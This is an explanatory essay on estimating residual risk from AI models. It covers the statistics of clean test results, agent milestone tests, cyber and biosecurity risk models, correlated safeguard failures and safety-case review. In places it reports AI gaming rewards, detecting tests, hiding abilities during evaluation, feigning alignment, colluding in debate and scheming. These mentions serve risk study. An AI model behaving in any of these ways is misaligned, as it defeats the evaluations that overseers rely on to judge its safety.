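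A developer might point instead to its record of safe releases. Littlewood and Strigini treated a development method the same way: after n successes in n projects, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of another is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. They thought it reasonable to start from ignorance because there was little quantitative evidence that most development methods succeed. If anything, they considered the formula optimistic, since it assumes that the next project resembles the previous ones. AI developers build each new model to do things that earlier models could not.

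Computers have since become much faster, so testers can run far more trials. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had shifted the limits, but noted that they had never set a fixed one. They wrote that as tests get longer, more of the doubt is about whether the test equipment works and whether the testers can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The same is true of language models. A developer can generate a million answers cheaply, but people cannot read them all, and an automated grader that misses a certain kind of harm will keep missing it however many answers it grades.

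### How far a clean result moves belief

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much reassurance a clean result can give. Suppose a developer says that a new model gives harmful answers to 0.05% of prompts, and a sceptic thinks the rate is 0.1%. For the sceptic's view against the developer's, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of:

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who gave the sceptic's view a 50% probability before the test had odds of 1. The clean result multiplies those odds by 0.77, lowering the probability to about 43.5%. No other outcome could have lowered it further. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result of a test can move the odds, given a fixed testing budget.

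The ceiling depends heavily on how common the harm is. The table shows the belief in the worse of two hypotheses after 520 prompts, starting from 50%. In each row, the harm is twice as common under the worse hypothesis as under the better one.

| Worse rate | Better rate | After a clean result | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 43.5% | 60.7% |
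| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 49.9% | 66.6% |

When harm is rare, a clean result is likely under both hypotheses, so it provides almost no evidence for either. A single harmful answer is much stronger evidence because it is twice as likely under the worse hypothesis.

Part of the weakness comes from comparing two rates that are close together. Kaur chose a factor of two because safety reports often claim that a new model has halved some rate of harm. But a bigger gap helps less than one might expect. Suppose we are 50% confident that a model's harm rate is 0.1%, and the alternative is that it never gives a harmful answer. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers that confidence only to about 37%. If the 0.1% rate is replaced with one in a million, the same result lowers it only to 49.99%.

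A clean result from a larger test can lower the odds that a model is unsafe by more, but Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a developer could feasibly run. Even with that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the worse rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the better rate is half of it. The test also needs to be larger when releasing an unsafe model would do more harm. A regulator who starts at even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should want the odds cut by a factor of 100. If the better rate is again half the worse one, that takes 915 clean prompts when the worse rate is 1% and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

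Most of Kaur's harm rates are assumptions, since few developers have published measured ones. Nobody knows whether the rates of harms that could contribute to a catastrophe are below 1 in 72,000. The rates also count only harmful answers, so estimating the risk of a disaster requires a further estimate of how often a harmful answer leads to serious harm. A test of prompts gives no information about that.

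### Common harms and sharper tests

By the same arithmetic, a clean result is much stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones. A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot regularly insults its users, for example. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to bring its chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight test sets are about that large or larger. As the table shows, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of a 1% rate from 50% to 6.8%. Kaur therefore rejects the view of some critics of AI testing that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

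Showing that one model is safer than another is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting that fall is 23%. A company could therefore halve its model's harm rate and have no good way to show it with these test sets, or it could claim an improvement that the data do not support.

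Testers can also learn more from each trial. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. The team reports success 90% of the time if the model has the dangerous ability and 10% of the time if it does not, perhaps because it mistakes a useless answer for a useful one. If the team reports failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and a 50% belief that the model is dangerous falls to 10%. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

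The experts' failure is informative because they succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If another team succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures by that team would provide slightly less evidence than one failure by the experts. Developers often publish only the success rate of their attacks, which does not distinguish the two teams. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, so counting each message as a trial would overstate the evidence.

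The percentages in this example are illustrative. To measure the 90%, a developer has to take a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and check how often the testers find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The approach suits abilities better than tendencies. To check whether testers would notice a tendency to seize control, a developer would have to train a model to have it, and that model might not behave like one that had developed it by accident. Safety cases combine tests with other evidence partly because of gaps like this.

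*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that a model will fail on each test query, even when that probability is very small, rather than recording only whether it fails. It then uses the highest probabilities to forecast the model's worst behaviour across a much larger number of queries. This could let developers use a modest test to forecast failures across billions of uses, which they could not test directly. The forecast depends on the trend in the highest probabilities continuing beyond the test queries, and on those queries resembling the ones users will send.

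### Tasks with several steps

Many of the tasks that worry researchers take several steps, and an AI agent may be able to try each step many times. If so, the meaning of a clean result depends on what the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a test that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. The researchers split a task into four milestones and gave the agent ten tries from the start of each one. Two early Gemini models failed all 40 attempts.

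An agent with the same chance of success, p, at every milestone would fail all 40 attempts with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. Setting this probability to 2.5%, a slightly stricter standard than the usual 5%, gives p of about 8.8%. The next step is to calculate how many attempts such an agent could make in the real world before its chance of finishing the whole task exceeded 1%.

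If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four milestones in a row. The chance of doing that from a given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. In a sequence of B attempts, a run of four can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) times that figure. This upper bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation shows that the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185.

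If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of finishing is about 0.8% after ten attempts and about 1.2% after eleven, so the same clean record supports only ten attempts. An agent that kept its progress and made 169 attempts would be more than 99.9% likely to finish. Real agents will often keep some of their progress. For example, an agent that has opened an account or saved working code does not usually lose it when the next step fails.

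The number of attempts also matters more when the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk if each failure erases all progress, but can multiply it by up to about 16 in a four-step task if failures erase none. A developer who reports a clean result should also report how long the agent will run and what it can save, because the risk depends heavily on both.

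Both limits assume that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it. An agent might learn from its failures or find a route that skips a milestone. Its failures might also share a cause, such as one missing skill, in which case gaining that skill would let it pass every milestone at once. Earlier research found that testing milestones separately can underestimate how often an agent completes a whole task. The Gemini models in the example are also years out of date, so the numbers illustrate the method but don't apply to current agents.

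### Test conditions and real use

A clean result applies to the conditions of the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that tells dogs from cats and correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 900 pictures of dogs and 100 of cats, and measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither used the mix of animals that the program would see in use.

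They could fix the problem by weighting their results, because people know roughly how many cats and dogs there are. Nobody has comparable figures for everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do, let alone for what attackers will think of next year. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which a model fails only on a kind of request that the test almost never includes but users often send. However many prompts from that test the model passed, the results would not set any upper limit on its failure rate in use.

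Kaur also compared two sets of test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is partly deliberate, since the test prompts imitate attacks and most users are not attackers. A test made up only of attacks may overstate how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. No one knows whether it understates the danger from real attackers, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

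Benchmarks can also miss differences between models that users would notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in real use.

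Testing on real conversations is one way to narrow the gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later compared the predictions with the real rates. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed substantially, the predicted direction of the change was correct 84% of the time.

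This is much better evidence than most developers have offered, and the researchers also reported where it fell short. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's, although it did better on most of the rates that had changed. Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

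Better simulation would not remove the limit on detecting rare events. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Dangerous behaviour that occurred once in a million conversations would probably go undetected in such a test. On a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

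## Models that add up safeguards

A harmful answer from an AI model leads to a disaster only if someone acts on it and several further steps succeed. People who build quantitative risk models try to estimate the risk from that whole sequence. They choose a scenario that ends in a specific harm, split it into steps and give each step a probability. They estimate how AI changes those probabilities, allow for safeguards, and calculate the total risk with a range of uncertainty. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used a similar method for nuclear power stations.

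In December 2025, researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI published two papers on using this approach for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

### From steps to a total

For AI-assisted crimes, the method multiplies four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 6% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is 100 × 20 × 0.06 × $200,000, or $24 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25%, the success rate from 6% to 7.2%, and the damage per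 success by 10%. The expected damage nearly doubles, to about $47.5 million a year, although none of the four numbers rose by more than a quarter.

The 6% would come from a chain of steps. An attacker who can try two independent ways into a network, with success chances of 50% and 20%, has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% chance of getting in. If the attacker, once inside, has a 40% chance of reaching the important files and, after reaching them, a 25% chance of encrypting them before anyone notices, the whole attack has a 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 6% chance of success.

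Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in that range. A computer fits a probability curve to each answer. It then draws one value at random from every curve and calculates the total, repeating these two steps many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo sampling, produces a spread of possible totals that shows how uncertain the experts are.

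Risk analysts often add a "leak" term to such a model for routes to harm they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they accept that they have not listed every route. Their totals therefore exclude the risk from unlisted routes, which is one of the main reasons why risk remains after safeguards.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The cyber model consists of nine separate models, for scenarios that range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state spies stealing secrets. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. They first used police, government and industry data to estimate the yearly damage without AI, which they call the "baseline". This baseline already includes the effect of safeguards such as antivirus software and backups, because they were in use when the data were collected.

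To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to detect, exploit or fix. For each step of an attack, experts had to assume that a particular task was the hardest an AI could do, then estimate an attacker's chance of success using that AI. This is a large extrapolation, because no data connect benchmark scores to real crime.

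The work is also slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, role-play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

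In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The biggest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. AI that could do every task in both benchmarks would increase the damage further. In some scenarios AI mainly added attacks, and in others it made them more successful or more costly.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts suggested that current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to be an artefact of the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that without AI the most likely value is 10 and the range is 1 to 100, which gives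 an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range of only 8 to 16, the average falls to 12, so the model records an improvement even though the expert's estimate was that AI makes things worse. Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical in this way.

Both the humans and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, and in places the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the language model's. The results for the eight scenarios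 without human estimates may therefore understate the risk. But the humans' estimates are not a reliable standard. One person's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the historical figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The ranges also get wider as the imagined AI gets more capable. More importantly for catastrophes, the experts estimated average damage. Murray and colleagues warn in their method paper that this probably underestimates the total when rare disasters cause much of the harm. They think the method could also work for loss of control and biological weapons, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Other researchers have surveyed experts about the risk from biological weapons.

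The cyber model does not include AI safeguards. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either because they have got around a company's safeguards or because they use a modified version of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Murray and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that people could still get around the safeguards on leading models. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The model also leaves out any new defences that potential victims might adopt in response.

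That multiplication should apply only to the damage that AI adds. Suppose a type of attack costs $100 million a year without AI and would cost $250 million if every attacker had unrestricted AI. If safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of getting unrestricted AI to 35%, and those who fail carry on without AI, the expected cost is $100 million + 0.35 × $150 million, or $152.5 million. Multiplying the whole $250 million by 0.35 would give $87.5 million, which is less than the attacks would cost if AI did not exist.

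### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually have more than one safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends this "defence in depth", including controls outside the model, such as limits on training data. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users ask, and filters what the model answers. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

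Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault defeats all three at once. Both filters might use a copy of the same model, for example, so that a trick that fools the model fools the filters too. The chance that an attack gets through is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

This is 21 times the estimate that assumed independence, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault. A fourth independent safeguard would lower it only to 2.01%, whereas halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to 1.1%. Butler and Finelli warned of the same problem with flight software written by separate teams. The problem may be worse for AI safeguards, because attackers look for shared faults and can reuse any they find.

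In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI safe to see which would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

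Other techniques had different weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned, but it could fail if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, might work despite collusion but could fail if a model was pretending. Using both would cover most of the seven conditions, if someone can make debate work in leading models and combine the two. Neither would help if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations, a weakness of six of the seven techniques. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models, so companies might not want to use it.

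Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on judgements rather than measurements. They are inconsistent about iterated amplification, a technique in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. In their summary table they mark it as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They considered only methods of training and designing models, not monitoring or limits on access, which might fail under other conditions. Their analysis is a good reason not to assume that safeguards fail independently, but it gives no probability to replace the 2%.

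Testing could also be a source of common-cause failure. If an AI system hides its abilities during tests, or the testers do not try hard enough to bring them out, the risk estimate will be too low in every scenario that uses the test results. Murray and colleagues have not yet included this possibility, but they expect it would matter more than any other number in their risk models.

### Risk that a rule does not reach

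Safeguards also leave risk wherever they do not apply. Suppose a regulation has the same 80% coverage and 90% compliance as the safeguard in the first worked example of residual risk, and the same 10% baseline, but 90% effectiveness instead of 70%. The risk that remains falls from about 5% to:

10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.5%

Only 0.72 percentage points of this risk come from safeguards failing where people follow them. The other 2.8 points come from actors that the regulation does not cover or that do not comply, so they would remain even if the safeguards were perfect.

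Extending the coverage from 80% to 90%, with everything else unchanged, would leave a risk of about 2.7%. In this example, covering half of the uncovered risk lowers the total slightly more than making the safeguards perfect would. Shared faults also matter less here than they do for a single company's safeguards, because an actor outside the regulation doesn't need to defeat any safeguards. If the regulation required three safeguards that all failed together 2.1% of the time, the remaining risk would be about 2.95%, compared with 2.81% if they were fully independent.

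The uncovered share might be large because of open-weight models. A regulator can require a company to filter requests to a model that runs on the company's own computers. It is much harder to stop someone from downloading an open-weight model, removing its safeguards and running it at home. Nobody has measured what share of catastrophic risk comes from such users, so the 80% is an assumption, as is the 90% for effectiveness.

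### Who accepts the remaining risk

A risk model can estimate the remaining risk, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. In industries that use safety cases, developers record what they have done about every hazard they could not eliminate. Feakins and colleagues explain that a "risk owner", or duty holder, then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. Their example is the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The training data are too vast for a developer to remove all the relevant information. The developer might therefore train the model to refuse such requests, add further guardrails because refusal training is imperfect, and record the risk that is left.

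British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the risk owner can stop reducing it once the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out that the usual way of scoring risk, by combining probability with severity, fails for human extinction, because even a tiny probability of an apparently infinite harm seems to outweigh everything else. They think the principle helps with this problem, but someone still has to judge what counts as disproportionate. An AI company that owns the risk gets most of the benefit of a release while everyone else bears most of the risk, which is a good reason for a regulator or outside reviewer to check its decision.

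In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case. They reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that DeepMind had openly listed several doubts about its argument but had not estimated how much risk those doubts represented or explained why the risk was acceptable. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm".

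The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that severe harm would require the stealth of a top human expert. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither accident involved stealth. These are strong counterexamples to the general claim, although an accident does not show that a model could deliberately cause similar harm unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. If it was only research, they held it to a stricter standard than it was meant to meet.

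### How confident to be in a safety case

An estimate of residual risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it, so some researchers have tried to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case. One method assigns a probability to each piece of evidence and combines these into a probability for the main claim. When an argument has many parts, reviewers must be nearly certain of each one to be confident in the main claim. If the claim depends on 20 independent statements and reviewers are 99% confident in each, their confidence in the claim is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To be 99% confident in the claim, they would need to be about 99.95% confident in every statement.

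Even if reviewers were certain about all 20, the main claim could still be false if the list was incomplete. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version of the method with a "leakage" setting, which is the probability that the main claim is false even if everything supporting it is true. If reviewers set it to 2%, their confidence in the main claim cannot exceed 98%. This setting serves the same purpose as the leak term that Murray and colleagues left out of the cyber model.

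Diemert and Weber estimated that such calculations take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, for a safety case with about 350 parts, which is typical of published examples. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision, and had software fill in most of the settings. A reviewer can confirm in five minutes that someone signed a document, but needs longer to decide whether a set of tests can show that a model is unable to deceive people, which was one of the main questions in the review of DeepMind's case.

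For AI, researchers have often not given a figure. Barrett and colleagues used verbal ratings because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" support for the same claim about real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp, and describes it as too immature to put a number on confidence or remaining doubt.

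### The charge of false precision

These choices reflect a common objection that quantitative models make guesses look like measurements. A total calculated from thousands of random draws can seem scientific even if every input is one person's hunch. Giving a range only partly solves the problem, because the range covers the uncertainty that the experts reported but not missing routes to harm or faults in the model's structure. In the cyber study, the language model's ranges were narrower than the humans', but nobody has shown that the greater confidence was justified.

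Murray and colleagues reply that describing risk in words relies on the same guesses but obscures them and makes them harder to correct. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, people know that something in the model is wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome. Experts can also say exactly which number they dispute when each step has its own. To test their review process, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert, and noticing planted errors does not show that the other nine numbers were right.

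The reply is most convincing for common crimes. One of the team's models predicts that gangs that both steal and encrypt their victims' data will attack much more often once AI can complete every task in BountyBench, and security companies should be able to check this. Forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe can't be corrected against yearly counts. Comparing experts' estimates with each other, or with a language model's, can reveal disagreement, but all the estimates might be wrong in the same direction.

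A possible compromise is to sort probabilities into broad bands that span orders of magnitude, an idea Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues. In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, so a band that wide is about as precise as the evidence allows.

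## A survey that asked experts to vary the safeguards

The cyber model assumes that attackers already have unrestricted AI, so it can't show how much risk would remain if safeguards held. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) addresses that question for biological risk. It summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They also estimated that chance assuming that AI had reached some new ability, or that companies and governments had adopted certain safeguards.

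Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some worked in leading molecular biology laboratories, while others worked at think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who go to such workshops may worry more about AI than most biologists do, so the panel may not represent the field.

The survey covered 13 possible AI abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Another was enabling half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. For the influenza scenario, the experts also considered two sets of safeguards. Under the model safeguards, leading AI models would be protected against jailbreaking, and nobody could download their weights. Under mandatory screening, major economies would require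 companies that sell made-to-order DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular AI ability | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers about AI abilities. In a milder scenario, where AI enabled only 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the two sets of safeguards again brought the experts' median (the middle answer when all are in order) close to 0.3%.

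The median was higher for a good test score (1.5%) than for half of all non-experts being able to make influenza (1.25%), although the second sounds far more dangerous. The experts may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities. The gap may also be noise in a survey of 46 people.

### Two thirds of the total, nine tenths of the added risk

The baseline for judging the safeguards is 1.25%, the risk in the influenza scenario without them. With the safeguards, the risk falls to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds. The Forecasting Research Institute uses "baseline" for a different figure, the 0.3%.

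The safeguards are more effective against the risk that AI adds. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the original 0.3% without the safeguards and 0.1 points with them, so the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The original 0.3% would remain even if they removed all of it, because it does not depend on AI having this ability. It includes the risk from people who already know how to make a virus, and probably from laboratory accidents, which the institute counted as human-caused in a later survey.

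The same numbers fit the basic relation between baseline and residual risk. Coverage is 0.95/1.25, or 76%, and compliance multiplied by effectiveness is about 89%:

1.25% × (1 − 0.76 × 0.89) ≈ 0.4%

The medians don't separate compliance from effectiveness. An expert who thought screening would work perfectly but some companies would ignore the law could give the same forecast as one who expected every company to comply but with screening that sometimes fails.

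The 76% also holds only if the safeguards leave the original 0.3% unchanged. That is probably too pessimistic about screening, because a company that checks every order would also check orders from people who had never used AI. If screening cut the original risk by a fifth, to 0.24%, AI would account for 0.16 points of the remaining 0.4%, and the safeguards would have removed about 83% of the added risk instead of 89%.

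The combined figure of 0.4% also doesn't show how much each set of safeguards contributes. If the two were equally good and failed independently, each would let through about 32% of the added risk, so that together they let through about a tenth (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.1). Either one alone would then leave a total risk of about 0.6%. Independence is more plausible here than for two filters that run on the same model, because model safeguards and screening protect different steps. But they could still fail together if a jailbroken model could help its user get past the screening.

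All of this arithmetic treats the medians as if they came from one person, and they may not. Suppose there were only three experts:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Expert C | 5% | 0.1% | 4.9 |

The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the survey, yet none of the three thinks that the safeguards would remove 0.85 points, and two think they would achieve very little. The real experts probably agreed with each other more than these three do, but we can't tell that from the medians alone. A better summary of opinion about the safeguards would be the median of the reductions that individual experts expect.

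Medians also don't show how high the highest answers are. TIME described the survey's medians as the views of the "average" respondent, but the average of a skewed set of forecasts can be much higher than the median. If nine people say 0.3% and one says 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is 1.27%.

### Assumed adoption and early arrival

The 0.4% is a forecast for a world that has adopted both sets of safeguards. Someone who thinks this has a 50% chance of happening, and that the risk would otherwise be 1.25%, should put the risk in the influenza scenario at about 0.83%. Partial adoption could reduce the risk much less than the share of the market it covers suggests. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the one that doesn't, and anyone who can download a capable open-weight model does not need to jailbreak a closed one.

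The United States was not close to requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders when Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* appeared in early 2026. An executive order by President Biden would have made federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump's replacement would have extended the requirement to other researchers, but the government missed the deadline for writing the new rules. Two senators had just introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

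The experts also misjudged how soon AI would reach the abilities the survey asked about. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Most expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, and most thought it would not match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably also reached a second ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

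The conditional forecast of a 1.5% annual risk may include the effects of AI abilities that o3 did not have. Experts who were told to imagine AI passing the test by early 2026, years ahead of their own forecasts, might have pictured a world where AI was advancing faster in every way. The forecast therefore doesn't establish that the median expert should now put the annual risk at 1.5%, although taken literally it implies this, and TIME ran the story under a headline about pandemics becoming five times more likely.

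Some evidence suggests that forecasters did not react to the news as the survey results implied they would. The institute surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months, and their median estimate for a slightly broader kind of outbreak was still 0.3%. They were not the same panel, and some may not have known about the result. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a fairer test.

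### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a real experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of novices who completed all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

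| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the 30 superforecasters and the 17 virologists. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions of how novices would manage it, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to learn. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, although their order held in most of the paper's checks.

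The trial was also small for such difficult tasks, with about five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group. The true success rate for novices using AI could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. That range shows that 27% was much too high, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped. If AI had doubled the novices' chances from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

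The experts in the 2025 survey expected AI to take longer to match virologists on a test than it did, while most of the forecasters in the later study expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. A high test score evidently led to less practical help than many of them assumed. This matters for the two scenarios in the 2025 survey, which had similar medians. AI had passed the virology test by April 2025, but a few months later it gave novices no measurable advantage on tasks that are only part of making a virus.

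The trial matters less for the estimated effect of the safeguards. The experts gave their estimates of 1.25% and 0.4% assuming that half of non-experts could already make influenza. The trial is evidence that this was far from true in mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about how high the risk would be, or how well screening would work, if it became true.

### How far the forecasters moved

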